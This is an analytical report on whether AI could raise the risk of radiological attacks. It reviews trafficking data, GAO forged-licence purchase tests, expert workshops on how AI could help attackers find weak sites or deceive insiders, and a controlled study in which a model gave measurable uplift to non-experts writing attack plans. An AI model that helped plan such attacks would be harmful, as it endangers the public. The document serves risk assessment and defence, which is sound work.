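All the plots described here took place before capable AI models existed. Plotters have since started using chatbots. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) identifies at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a similar set of plots, with examples involving explosives. No publicly known plot from 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined radioactive material with AI. That is mildly reassuring, but a typical year before AI had only one or two radiological events, so a two-year gap would not be surprising.

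New cases are unlikely to show soon whether AI makes radiological plots more likely to succeed. If AI doubled the share of plots that lead to use, from 7% to 14%, researchers would need roughly 300 plots from before the change and 300 from after it to distinguish the increase reliably from chance. START's database has about 57 radiological events in 35 years, so at that pace the second group alone would take more than 180 years to collect. Researchers will have to rely on experiments and on analysis of the separate steps of a plot.

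Radioactive material has continued to reach private buyers. In October 2026, a man from Hadley, Massachusetts, admitted illegally importing plutonium from Russia and selling radioactive material to customers in the United States and abroad, according to the US Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Pleads Guilty to Illegally Importing and Selling Plutonium From Russia* (2026). It describes offences of import, sale and illegal possession, but no attack plot. So far, the people who have radioactive material have mostly not been the people who want to use it as a weapon, and AI would matter more if it made the material easier for would-be attackers to get.

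## Could AI make a strong source easier to obtain?

AI could help someone decide where to look for a radioactive source, plan how to get it and deceive the people who control it. There is no publicly known case of AI helping anyone get a strong source, and specialists have studied the possibility mainly for nuclear facilities. How much AI could help depends largely on the controls, because some rely on people judging information and others on locks, alarms and detectors.

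### What protects high-activity sources

A hospital or company needs a licence from the regulator to hold radioactive material, and the licence limits the type and amount. Regulators also keep registers of licence holders and track dangerous sources from one owner to the next. The United States does this through its Web-Based Licensing System and National Source Tracking System. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, discusses both in *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024).

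Licence holders also have to guard the material. For the top two categories, NRC regulations require them to vet anyone with unescorted access and detect and respond to any attempt to remove a source without permission. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), the NRC and 40 states share responsibility for about 80,000 quantities of material in these categories.

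Radiation detectors at borders and scrapyards may find a missing source. The IAEA (2019) noted in a fact sheet that reports of stray radioactive material rose between 2003 and 2005, as countries were installing more of these detectors. Governments can also permanently remove a source from a site, so that a thief can't steal it from there even with AI assistance. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, or NNSA (2026), announced in August that it and a Pentagon agency had removed a high-risk source from a facility in Guatemala.

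A language model could affect some of these controls more than others. Licensing and vetting require someone to decide whether a document or an applicant is genuine, and models are good at producing convincing text. Text has no effect on a lock or a radiation detector, although a person still has to respond to the alarm.

### What the trafficking figures show

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database collects reports of nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped regulatory control, whether through theft, loss, smuggling or careless disposal. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), it contains 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025. The IAEA sorts them by whether they had a connection with trafficking or malicious use:

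| Connection with trafficking or malicious use | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| Undetermined | 1,120 | 24% |
| None, or unlikely | 3,147 | 68% |

Even the 359 incidents in the first row were mostly motivated by money. BusinessLIVE's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024) reported that almost 86% of such incidents were trafficking for profit, fewer than 2% were malicious use, and the rest were scams and frauds. If the share of malicious use is still below 2%, the database contains at most seven known cases in 33 years.

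The number of incidents probably did not rise sharply in 2025, the most recent year with figures. States reported 236 incidents that year, compared with 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older events, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). The IAEA (2025) considered three of the 2024 incidents likely to involve trafficking or malicious use.

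High-activity sources probably account for few of the incidents, since few of the sources in use are high-activity, but the IAEA's fact sheets for 2018 and its announcement for 2024 give no count of them. The IAEA said that some incidents in 2018 involved sources as strong as Category 2. It also said that authorities recover a high proportion of lost or stolen sources in Categories 1 to 3 because they make a concerted effort to find them. Most incidents involving weaker sources have no later report of a recovery. Anyone who steals a strong source should therefore expect a serious search, which leaves less time to complete an attack.

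The database has large gaps. Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. The IAEA does not know how many illegal sales succeed. It said in its 2019 fact sheet that most incidents of undetermined intent involved stolen or missing material, so some of the 1,120 could have led to trafficking or malicious use.

The figures do show that the typical trafficker is an opportunist. The IAEA describes most trafficking as poorly planned, by people who lack resources and technical skill. A chatbot could help such people improve a lot. But most of them want to make money, and better planning would not turn them into terrorists, though it might make them better suppliers to someone else.

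Some traffickers are more capable. In 2024 the IAEA said that no well-organised case had occurred for almost a decade, but its 2026 fact sheet mentions a few cases over the past decade that appeared better organised and resourced. Late reporting or a real change in trafficking could explain the difference.

Fraud also makes the illegal market hard to use. Some sellers offer ordinary material as radioactive, so an attacker has to work out which offers are real. AI could make that harder by making the frauds more convincing. The net effect of AI on this market might therefore be small, or it might even make a source harder to obtain.

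### The covert purchase tests

GAO has tested the legal market by trying to obtain licences and radioactive material fraudulently. White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, reported that in an earlier test GAO investigators applied for three licences and obtained one. In the latest known test, described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators used forged licences to buy radioactive material from two American vendors. They paid but refused the deliveries, and the material went safely back to the senders. A third order failed because of the forged licence, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*.

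Two of the three orders succeeded, but three orders are too few to estimate how often forgery would work. If the orders were like independent trials, the true success rate could be from about 9% to 99%, at 95% confidence. The material also ranked below the top two categories, which have stricter rules, so the test does not show that forged papers would work for a high-activity source.

GAO and the NRC disagree about how serious such a purchase would be, partly because they count different kinds of harm. GAO wants the rules to account for economic damage, such as the cost of cleanup and abandoned property, which NNSA and the Department of Homeland Security already weigh heavily. The NRC bases its rules on deaths and health effects. A dirty bomb is more likely to cause disruption than mass casualties, so the NRC's approach could leave out much of the harm.

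After learning of the 2022 test, the NRC reminded licence holders of their duty to check a buyer's licence. It was already working on a rule that would have required stronger checks. In March 2024 the commissioners announced that they could not decide on the draft, and by March 2026 they had taken no further action, according to GAO. NRC staff have also been working on licences that are harder to forge, but they put this off to finish other computer work and expect to complete the new licences in early 2027. In GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June letter, the head of GAO told the NRC's chairman that the agency had still not added the security features to licences.

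Meanwhile, in April 2026, the NRC proposed removing or relaxing several other requirements, which protect material in the top two categories. The NRC argues that these requirements are outdated or duplicate others, and that security would not suffer because licence holders would still have to detect and respond to attempted theft. The final rule is due on 31 March 2027, according to a timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports nuclear energy. If the NRC is wrong about security, strong sources could become easier to obtain for reasons unrelated to AI.

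The covert tests have mixed implications for estimates of AI's effect. They show that the barrier was weaker than it appeared, because a seller who accepts a buyer as legitimate hands over the material, and the buyer never has to get past locks and guards. An estimate that considers only theft would miss this.

But the investigators succeeded without AI. GAO began the operation in 2020 and published the results four months before ChatGPT was released. Their success is therefore part of the baseline for judging AI's effect, and the tests are evidence of a weakness in licensing, not of uplift. Someone who can already produce a convincing forgery gains little from a model that can do the same.

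GAO's investigators were also professionals, with a budget and no fear of prison. A less capable person would have a lower chance of success without AI, and so could gain more from it. The tests didn't measure how much more, because none of them involved AI. The gain would also depend on the seller. If the seller confirms a licence directly with the regulator, the quality of a forgery doesn't matter.

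### How AI might weaken security

The most detailed public analysis comes from workshops in 2025 that brought AI developers together with nuclear security experts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, organised them with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) names three ways in which AI could, in theory, weaken security:

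- combining scattered public information to find vulnerabilities
- planning an attack and refining the plan
- deceiving or manipulating people, including insiders

The Forum calls this list preliminary and expects AI to speed up existing threats more than create new ones. None of these abilities is specific to nuclear facilities, and all three depend on gathering and interpreting information about a site and its staff. The nuclear industry has long published a great deal about its operations so that the public can hold it to account. The Forum points out that this may have been less risky when people often had to request documents and read them by hand.

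The Forum also says that an attacker would have to get past several independent layers of security at a nuclear facility, and that the most sensitive material has the strongest protection. Help with deceiving a staff member, for example, might defeat one layer but leave the others intact. This is a reason to doubt that getting better at one task, such as writing a persuasive message, would increase the chance of a successful theft by a similar amount.

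In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Lackner and Kara (2025), two of the workshops' organisers, divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and acquiring skills, and carrying it out. The experts they consulted generally agreed that AI would help most with choosing a target and planning, where information matters most. They expected it to help attackers find a suitably weak target faster, and thought it less likely to produce entirely new kinds of attack. An attacker would probably still need physical access to complete an attack on one of the highest-risk facilities.

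Some of the experts were not convinced that the newest models add much, because software could already sift large amounts of data before these models existed. How much a model adds depends on what the user could do without it. A trained analyst who already uses specialised data tools may gain little from a chatbot, but a non-expert who could never have operated those tools may gain much more, because they can ask questions in ordinary language. The experts' main meetings took place in July and October 2025, so they were also judging models that are now more than a year old.

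Both papers draw on the same workshops, which the Forum funded, so they are not independent. They report expert opinion, and neither tested whether people with AI could plan a theft better than people without it. The Forum's members also have an interest in the answer, because the Forum suggests that strengthening nuclear facilities may be more useful than concentrating on what AI models can do, which would leave much of the work to other people. The suggestion could still be right. The Forum bases it on the view that an attacker's main obstacle is access to material, not a lack of hazardous knowledge, and the record of past radiological plots partly supports that view.

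### How much a better choice of target could matter

Better planning would most plausibly make a source easier to get by improving the choice of target. The earlier worked example assumed that the chance of obtaining a source stayed at 2% even when planning was certain to succeed. That assumption would be wrong if AI helped an attacker find an easier target.

How badly it fails depends on how uneven the protection is. Suppose 100 sites hold suitable sources. At 98 of them a thief has a 1% chance of success, and at the other two the chance is 20%. These numbers are invented. A thief who picks a site at random has an average chance of

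(98 × 1% + 2 × 20%) / 100 = 1.38%

A thief who could identify one of the two weak sites would have a 20% chance, more than 14 times as high. If the other steps in the earlier example stayed the same, the chance of a successful attack would rise from about 0.25% to 3.6%. But if all the sites were equally well protected, knowing more about them would not help the thief choose.

Partial knowledge would help a thief far less. If a model could rule out half of the well-protected sites but could not tell which of the remaining 51 were weak, the thief's chance would rise only to about 1.7%. A large gain requires accurate information about which individual sites are weak. A confident but mistaken answer from the model could leave the thief with a worse chance than choosing a site at random.

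The example also shows why AI might make uneven protection more dangerous. Bringing the two weak sites up to the standard of the rest would reduce the random thief's chance from 1.38% to 1%, but would cut the well-informed thief's chance from 20% to 1%. If AI made the weak sites easier to identify, they would account for much more of the risk.

Attackers do not choose targets at random, and this limits what AI can add. An insider already knows one site well. Others choose a target because it is nearby or because they know someone who works there. The fair comparison is between the target an attacker would choose with AI and the one they would choose without it.

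### From nuclear facilities to radioactive sources

Neither of the two papers studied the theft of a radioactive source. The workshops concentrated on stealing material for a nuclear weapon and on sabotaging a nuclear facility. Lackner and Kara say that a key first step is to find out whether AI can help an attacker overcome a facility's security. In a footnote, their only mention of high-activity sources, they say this is also true of facilities with high-activity radioactive material, but that their report leaves those out to keep its scope clear. They offer no evidence that the answer is the same for those facilities.

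AI could matter more for obtaining radioactive sources than for obtaining weapons-usable nuclear material. Radioactive sources are more widely available and often less secure, as the National Academies note. If their protection also varies more from place to place, an attacker has more to gain from choosing a target well, and would then face fewer layers of security. At a heavily guarded nuclear site, even an excellent plan might fail because a small group could not overcome the guards.

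AI could also matter less for radioactive sources than for nuclear facilities. Much of the concern about nuclear facilities comes from the huge volume of technical documents that regulators and operators publish about them. A company that owns a single source probably publishes much less, which would leave a model with less to work from. Where security is weak, a thief may not need a sophisticated plan, and most of the opportunists in the IAEA's records seem to have managed without one, so help with planning would add little.

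It is unclear which of these effects is larger, and the answer may differ between countries. The answer depends on how much information about sources is public, how evenly governments protect those sources, and how good attackers' plans would be without AI.

### Computer attacks and AI agents

Lackner and Kara report that AI models' ability to write code could also make it easier to attack a nuclear facility's computers, either as an end in itself or to support a physical attack. A computer attack alone might do serious damage if the goal is sabotage. But stealing a radioactive source requires someone to take it away, so a computer attack could at most weaken the controls around it.

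Some of those controls increasingly rely on computers. Electronic licences and central registers make it harder to cheat with a forged document, but their benefit depends partly on how well regulators protect them against attackers who have AI. This is not a good argument for staying with paper, which GAO's investigators have already defeated.

AI no longer only supplies information. AI agents can carry out a series of actions on a computer, such as searching, sending messages and running software, with little or no supervision. Lackner and Kara included agents in their study and advise nuclear facilities to prepare for attackers with increasingly autonomous AI. They also note that an attacker could automate some of the necessary skills instead of learning or paying for them.

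AI agents weaken one of the main reasons for thinking that AI adds little. The specialists whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed doubted that someone who needs AI to answer basic questions could act on the answers. But if an agent can do part of the work, the user's understanding matters less for that part. An agent might also replace an accomplice, leaving fewer people who could reveal the plot.

Agents could also make it easier to try repeatedly. If each deception had an independent 1% chance of working, fifty attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success. But real attempts would not be independent. A failed deception can alert its target, who may warn others, and regulators can warn every licence holder, as the NRC did after GAO's test. Each attempt could then make the next one harder and leave more evidence for investigators.

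The people who protect radioactive sources can use the same abilities. A licence holder could use a model to find out what information about its site is public, or an AI agent to check orders for signs of fraud. Lackner and Kara recommend using AI to detect deceptive emails. Defenders have an advantage because they already know details of their sites that an attacker has to infer. But defenders also have to act on what they find, and the slow response to GAO's tests suggests that this can take years.

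Even a very capable AI agent working online could not take possession of the source. A person would have to do that, risking arrest and, if the source is strong, exposure to its radiation.

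## Could AI help with handling and dispersing the material?

AI could help a non-expert avoid some mistakes in handling and dispersing radioactive material, but it can't supply protective equipment or test whether a device works. There is no known case to study, so the evidence comes from accidents, security studies and official estimates of what an attack would do.

### The danger to whoever takes a source

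A strong source is safe to handle only while its equipment contains the radiation. An unshielded source in the top two of the IAEA's five categories can kill within minutes to days. According to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019), Category 1 begins at 1,000 times the amount that can cause permanent injury, and Category 2 at ten times. A thief handling a source in either category therefore has little margin for error.

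The categories describe the danger to someone near the source, not the damage that spreading the material could do. According to the National Academies' *Managing the Risks and Benefits of Radioactive Sources* (2024), they cover only deterministic effects, which are injuries that follow directly from the dose a person received. They leave out stochastic effects, such as cancers that appear in some fraction of a large population after low doses, as well as economic and social disruption.

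An accident in Goiânia, Brazil, shows what can happen to people who take a strong source. In September 1987, two people looking for scrap metal broke into an abandoned radiotherapy institute and took a treatment machine, not knowing that it was radioactive. The source inside came open, and its contents reached several families. Four people died and 20 went to hospital. Officials monitored more than 112,000 people and found 249 of them contaminated. GAO attributes the worst contamination to people handling the material without knowing it was dangerous.

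The radiation did not prevent the theft, however. The scavengers removed the machine, and the material spread through a community before anyone stopped it.

### Does the danger protect the source?

"Self-protection" is security specialists' term for the idea that a source's own radiation will stop a thief. In a 2006 position paper, the International Irradiation Association, which represents companies that use radiation to sterilise products, argued that self-protection makes a successful theft much less likely unless the thief has specialised equipment. The association had an interest in this argument, as it was responding to proposals for tighter US rules and warned that rising security costs could make its members' work uneconomical.

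By 2025 the International Irradiation Association was more cautious. *Security of Radioactive Sources Used in Industrial Radiation Processing* (2025), its joint guide with the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS) for companies that hold such sources, advises against relying on self-protection. The guide points out that radiation fully protects a source only if it disables the thief before the crime is complete. Even a very high dose may not act that quickly, and some attackers are willing to die. NNSA supported the guide, but it is industry advice, not a government study.

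The two positions are compatible, because the danger could reduce the number of successful thefts and still be a poor substitute for locks and guards. The size of the reduction depends on who the thief is.

The danger of handling radioactive material can't deter people who don't know about it. According to the International Irradiation Association and WINS, many incidents involved thieves who wanted only a vehicle or scrap metal and didn't know what they had taken. An attacker who expects to die may know the danger and carry on anyway. The need for self-protection is therefore most likely to deter people who understand the risk and want to live. No one has published a good estimate of how many would-be attackers fit that description.

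An attacker can also be injured without failing. In the product model, the chance of handling a source successfully is the chance that the attacker remains able to go on to the next step, even if the dose later kills them. Radiation sickness might still expose a slower plot if it sent someone to a hospital, where doctors could recognise the cause and alert the police.

### What AI could add to handling

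Hospitals, universities and companies teach radiation safety to the people who work with sources, and governments publish basic advice for the public. A chatbot that repeats this material helps little more than a textbook would. It also can't supply protective equipment or the hands-on practice that makes a trained worker competent.

Even professionals make mistakes when handling radioactive sources. In 2019, a contractor hired to remove a strong source from a research building, under a US government programme set up to do such work safely, accidentally released a small amount of its contents. According to the National Academies, 13 workers and observers received low doses. If the main difficulty is doing the work rather than knowing the rules, a novice with a chatbot would still lack the necessary skill.

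AI could help more with recognising a danger. Someone who found an unfamiliar object could describe it or upload a photograph, and a model might identify it as a possible radioactive source. In Goiânia that could have saved lives. The same answer might make a person who wanted a weapon more careful, or it might frighten them into giving up. An attacker who had underestimated the risk would be more likely to give up after an accurate answer, so better information does not always weaken a barrier.

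A model's mistakes would also matter more here than in most practical work. Stewart wrote in 2024 that it would be "foolhardy" to rely on a language model for any safety-critical task, because models sometimes made things up. Models have improved a great deal since then, but an error would be just as dangerous. The learner with the badly machined part could try a remedy, see that it had failed and ask again. Radiation is invisible, so a person who has followed bad advice may not find out until they fall ill, and the first mistake could be fatal. Repeated trial and correction with a chatbot is therefore much less useful here than in a workshop.

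AI is most likely to help people who have a source, know it is dangerous, want to survive and lack training. This group is probably small. Thieves who don't know what they have taken won't ask how to handle it, attackers who accept death need less advice, and many insiders are already trained.

### What is already public about dispersal

Governments, academics and journalists have discussed dirty bombs openly for decades. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on their likely effects in March 2002, as Zimmerman recalled in the American Physical Society's newsletter in 2004. According to the National Research Council's *U.S.-Russian Collaboration in Combating Radiological Terrorism* (2007), press reports of trafficking and online discussions attributed to terrorist groups had contributed to international concern. Rosoff and von Winterfeldt's analysis of dirty bomb plots,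 published the same year, used only public information.

This literature is mostly about consequences and prevention, and it doesn't provide a tested design. But the general idea of a dirty bomb was familiar long before language models existed, so it belongs in the baseline for judging them.

Carrying out a radiological attack takes more than knowing the general idea. The International Irradiation Association and WINS note that attackers who obtain a source will still fail without the technical skill to use it. Whether AI can provide that skill depends on what the skill involves.

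### Facts, judgement and calculation

Someone planning to disperse radioactive material could use AI to find facts, judge which ones are right, and calculate what would happen.

A chatbot adds little by finding general facts, because they are already public. It could find them faster, translate them or explain them in simpler words, which could matter to someone who would otherwise give up. But a person willing to commit a serious crime would probably also be willing to spend a few days reading.

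Judgement is harder to get from a search engine, because public sources disagree and a non-expert may not know which to believe. In 2002, the US attorney general said the radioactive material in a dirty bomb "can cause mass death and injury". Experts at the Senate hearing that year had testified that such a device was unlikely to kill or injure anyone beyond the area destroyed by its explosives. A reader who found only the attorney general's statement would have badly misunderstood the weapon. The National Academies warn that public information about improvised nuclear devices is plentiful but can be inaccurate, and the same is probably true of radiological ones. Barot seems to have misread some of the material he found, and a search engine would have given him more material without helping him interpret it.

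Small improvements in judgement can add up if a plan depends on several choices. Suppose there are five, and a non-expert has a 60% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all five right is

0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8%

If a model raised the chance for each choice to 90%, the result would be

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. In practice, one misunderstanding, from the person or the model, could spoil several choices at once. A non-expert who can't spot errors in published sources may be no better at spotting them in a chatbot's answers. The gain depends on how often the model is right about this subject and on whether users ask about the things they have misunderstood. People seldom ask about assumptions they don't know they're making, although a model that reviews a whole plan might catch them.

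Calculation means estimating how material would spread and what harm it would do. Stewart expected that language models would first make existing simulation software easier to use, and perhaps later replace some of it. Models now write and run code far better than when he made that prediction, so programming is becoming less of an obstacle.

However, a calculation is only as reliable as its inputs. Someone who doesn't know how their own device would behave can't get that information from a model, because nobody has measured it. If they entered a guess, the software would return a precise figure that was no more reliable than the guess. Checking the guess would require tests, which take equipment and time, could injure the people doing them and might attract attention.

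Estimates of a dirty bomb's effects can be uncertain even when they come from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory with far better resources than any terrorist group. Sandia researchers estimated the effects of an attack in two studies, using models of regional infrastructure and realistic knowledge of devices. According to GAO, they did not quantify the uncertainty in their results or the range of possible scenarios. They also lacked the time and resources to make the second study as rigorous as the first, so they scaled some of its results from the earlier work. Sandia was estimating national economic losses, a much larger task than an attacker would face, but the attacker would know less and would have no experienced colleagues to notice an implausible answer.

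Even the states that pursued radiological weapons had trouble dispersing the material, which suggests that knowledge alone was not enough to achieve the military effects they wanted. Their experience is weaker evidence about terrorists, who might be satisfied with much smaller effects.

### What the attacker wants to achieve

Whether dispersal is a serious barrier depends on the attacker's goal. Official assessments generally expect a dirty bomb to cause few deaths from radiation but major disruption. At a 2018 meeting held by GAO and the National Academies on how to assess the risk, 18 experts generally agreed that early deaths from radiation were unlikely, and that economic damage and deaths during an evacuation were more relevant. One thought causing economic harm was the main reason a terrorist would use such a device.

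The Sandia studies gave similar results. For an attack with a large device in a major US city, the researchers estimated:

- no early deaths from radiation
- about 1,500 deaths from the evacuation
- about $30 billion in economic damage

For a much smaller device, they again estimated no early radiation deaths, about 800 deaths from the evacuation, and $24 billion in damage. One of GAO's experts thought the costs could be higher, because local communities tend to want a more thorough clean-up than federal guidance recommends.

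The NRC did not consider this evidence enough to change its rules, but its own 2014 guidance also predicts few radiation deaths and significant social and economic effects.

Accidents show that even unplanned contamination can be very disruptive. In Goiânia, officials monitored about 450 people for every person they found contaminated. The accident affected 85 houses, and the clean-up took three years and cost tens of millions of dollars. The 2019 accident caused low doses at most, but it forced more than 200 researchers and other staff to move out of the building and interrupted more than 80 research programmes. The National Academies report that NNSA expected the total cost to exceed $100 million.

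Nobody in either case was trying to disperse radioactive material or had any skill in doing so. This supports the view that a crude attack could cause disruption, but it doesn't prove it, because neither accident was an attack and both cost far less than the losses in the Sandia estimates. The Sandia studies don't show what a badly made device would do, because they compared devices of different sizes and both relied on realistic knowledge of how such devices work.

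Fear could make up for some of an attacker's lack of skill. The National Academies committee thought that a device that did very little physical damage could still have far-reaching psychological and political effects. The size of those effects would depend partly on how the authorities and the public responded, and not only on the attacker's technical ability.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that the number of people a dirty bomb kills or injures would depend partly on its sophistication and might not be much higher than for a conventional bomb. A lack of skill in dispersal would therefore probably limit casualties more than disruption.

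To see what this means for AI, suppose that causing disruption requires getting only one particular choice right out of the five in the earlier example, while causing mass casualties requires getting all five right. The table also gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds, using the earlier invented figures of 50% for planning, 2% for obtaining a source and 60% for handling it.

| | Disruption (one choice) | Mass casualties (all five) |
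|---|---|---|
| Dispersal succeeds, without AI | 60% | 7.8% |
| Dispersal succeeds, with AI | 90% | 59% |
| Whole attack succeeds, without AI | 0.36% | 0.05% |
| Whole attack succeeds, with AI | 0.54% | 0.35% |

The same improvement in judgement from AI's help with dispersal multiplies the chance of disruption by 1.5 and the chance of mass casualties by about 7.6, though disruption remains more likely. Obtaining a source is still the limiting step for both.

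The figures for mass casualties are probably too high even as an illustration, because they rest on the assumption that someone who made every choice correctly would succeed. Sandia's researchers assumed realistic knowledge of devices and still expected no early deaths from radiation. If they were right, the nature of the weapon is the main limit on such deaths, and better advice could not remove that limit. However, they modelled only two scenarios, early deaths do not include cancers that might appear years later, and the National Academies do not rule out some loss of life.

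The estimated death toll also depends on which deaths an analyst counts. Sandia based its estimates of evacuation deaths on the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, where already vulnerable people were most at risk. If such deaths count, an attack could kill hundreds of people without exposing any of them to a dangerous dose. Preventing those deaths would depend on how well the authorities managed the evacuation.

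A radiological exposure device irradiates people without spreading material, so AI help with dispersal is irrelevant to it. The International Irradiation Association and WINS consider such a device the main concern if someone steals an industrial source. The attacker would still have to obtain and handle a strong source, so the danger to the thief matters more in that case.

Of the three kinds of help, judgement is the most likely to make a difference to a non-expert and the easiest to study safely. Researchers can ask people to write or correct a plan, with and without a model, and have specialists grade the results without anyone going near a radioactive source.

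## What did controlled tests of AI-assisted planning find?

The main public evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, who found that an AI model helped non-experts write better plans for a radiological attack. They tested 527 non-experts on four types of weapon, and only the radiological plans improved enough to meet their standard for "material uplift". The study assessed only written plans, so it could not show whether the plans would have worked.

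### How the study worked

Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to take part. More than 2,000 registered, and the researchers checked their education and experience and matched those who qualified to a type of weapon. The radiological part had 120 participants in three groups:

- The search-only group (42 people) wrote a plan using the internet through a traditional search engine.
- The model-first group (35 people) wrote a plan with the AI model's help from the start.
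- The revision group (43 people) wrote a plan using the search engine, then revised it with the model's help.

All participants had six hours to write a plan. The revision group came back for another four hours with the model. The researchers tried to give each group a similar mix of people with and without experience using language models.

Each participant played a fictional lone attacker with little money. The researchers chose the type of weapon, the material and the target. Participants had to explain how they would get what they needed, prepare the weapon, use it, stay safe and get past security.

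Fixing these choices made the plans easier to compare, but also removed some decisions where advice might matter. The study can't show whether a model would have steered people towards an easier target, or told someone like Barot that a radiological weapon was unlikely to kill many people.

Participants who had the model held 6,829 conversations with it across all four types of weapon, or about 19 for each plan. The average conversation had about four messages, counting both questions and answers. People seem to have asked many short questions instead of working through a whole plan in one long conversation.

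At least two technical experts and two operational experts then graded each plan, without knowing whether its author had used the model. The technical experts scored each step for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The operational experts, who knew about terrorism, policing or intelligence work, judged whether security forces would stop the plot and whether the attacker would manage the non-scientific tasks. Both groups also estimated the chance that the whole plan would succeed. If two graders disagreed widely, another expert also scored the plan.

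There are two reasons to be cautious about the grades. First, staff removed any mention of the model from the plans, but AI-written text often has a recognisable style, so some graders may have guessed which plans had the model's help. Second, technical graders for the radiological plans could qualify through decades of work at a nuclear reactor, which would teach them a lot about radiation but not necessarily how hard it is to obtain a radioactive source illegally.

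### The standard for material uplift

Gupta and colleagues looked at each measure separately, such as the accuracy of one step. An improvement counted as material if it was statistically significant and also at least 10% of the length of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100%, that means at least 10 percentage points. It had to meet both conditions in each of two comparisons:

- Generative uplift compares the model-first group's plans with the 85 plans that the other two groups wrote using the search engine.
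- Revisionist uplift compares the revision group's final plans with their own first drafts.

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, usually less than 5% of the time. A study that makes many comparisons will probably find a few "significant" results by luck, so the researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% cut-off by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, for example, the cut-off would be 0.25%.

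The correction makes false alarms less likely, but it also makes real effects easier to miss. As a hypothetical example, suppose scores on a measure have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 35 plans in one group, 85 in the other and 20 comparisons, the gap between the groups would have to reach about 12 points to be significant. If a model improved the average score by 10 points, the result would usually not be significant. The study therefore doesn't rule out that the model helped with the other three types of weapon.

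In the revisionist comparison, the revision group spent four extra hours on their plans, and no group spent four extra hours revising with only a search engine, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra time or from looking at the plan again on another day. The generative comparison avoids this problem because everyone in it had six hours. A finding of material uplift required a measure to improve in both comparisons, so extra time alone could not have produced one, but it could have made one easier to reach.

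### What the experts found

The table gives the main results for each type of weapon. The expert-level column shows the share of the model's assistance that graders thought was as good as an expert's teaching. The chance of delivery is the lower of the grading panels' average estimates for plans written or revised with the model. The last column shows the threshold the researchers derived from past cases.

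| Type of weapon | Material uplift | Expert-level | Chance of delivery | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

For the nuclear scenario, "delivery" meant stealing and smuggling the material, not using a weapon.

The quality of a model's answers doesn't show how much uplift it provides. Graders rated the model's help as expert-level about equally often for chemical and radiological plans, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift over the search engine.

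Gupta and colleagues call the radiological result "slightly above" the threshold in a table comparing their study with earlier ones. They probably mean the improvement over the search engine, since 23% is more than three times the 7% threshold for delivery. They therefore found that the model made a measurable difference, but not that it turned non-experts into capable attackers.

It is less clear which parts of the plans improved. The researchers' discussion describes "significant generative uplift" in the technical measures but doesn't name the steps where it occurred. They list learning "why and where" the model helped as a high priority for later work. The location of the uplift matters because help with obtaining a source would be much more worrying than help with describing protective measures.

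The researchers also don't explain why radiological plans benefited most. A radiological weapon needs no chemical synthesis or biological culture, so the score may have depended more on understanding the subject and less on laboratory technique. Non-experts may also find public information about radiation unusually hard to interpret. Either explanation would support the idea that AI helps mainly by improving judgement, but the study didn't test them.

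The model did not always help. In at least one of the four domains, the generative and revisionist comparisons had significant results in opposite directions. Someone who starts with a model may follow its suggestions, while someone who already has a plan may add good ideas to bad ones or replace a sound idea with a worse one.

### What the 23% figure means

The 23% figure covers only plans made with the model's help, so it does not measure uplift. The uplift would be three percentage points if experts had given the search-engine plans a 20% chance, and 18 points if they had given them 5%.

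The 7% threshold is the share of past radiological plots that led to actual use. It can't replace the missing baseline because those plots differed from the test plans. Some of the plotters may have lost interest, run out of money or never finished a plan, whereas every participant in the study had to complete every part of the plan, and the graders did not have to consider whether the attacker would give up. Plans written with only a search engine might therefore also have scored above 7%.

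The graders' estimates also fit poorly with the historical record. They rated AI-assisted radiological plans about twice as likely as chemical ones to result in delivery, but past chemical plots were nearly eight times as likely as radiological ones to end in use. The scenarios may explain part of the gap, since the researchers chose a single chemical agent, while past plotters could pick whatever was easiest. Still, the estimates are probably more useful for comparing plans of the same type than for predicting real outcomes.

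Attackers need a radioactive source before they can deliver a radiological weapon, so if the graders were consistent, they must also have given the fictional attackers at least a 23% average chance of obtaining one. That is remarkably high for non-experts with little money. It seems more likely that the graders were too generous to plans that looked convincing on paper than that strong sources are much easier to get than the record of past plots suggests, because a written plan can't show how a guard or seller would respond.

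The estimates for casualties raise similar doubts. The goal in the radiological scenario was to expose 100 people to dangerous radiation. Gupta and colleagues set the threshold for casualties at 2%, based on the one past radiological case with 50 casualties, since none had reached 100. Graders gave the AI-assisted plans a 21% chance of reaching their goal. Combined with the 23% chance of delivery, this implies that about nine in ten delivered weapons would reach it. None of the three real uses did, and Sandia's researchers expected no early radiation deaths even from a large device. The gap between the graders' estimate and this evidence is smaller than it looks, because exposing people to dangerous radiation is easier than killing them.

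The technical and operational experts also disagreed about which plans were better:

| Chance of delivery, radiological plans | Technical experts | Operational experts |
|---|---|---|
| Model-first group | 28% | 21% |
| Revision group, final plans | 17% | 28% |
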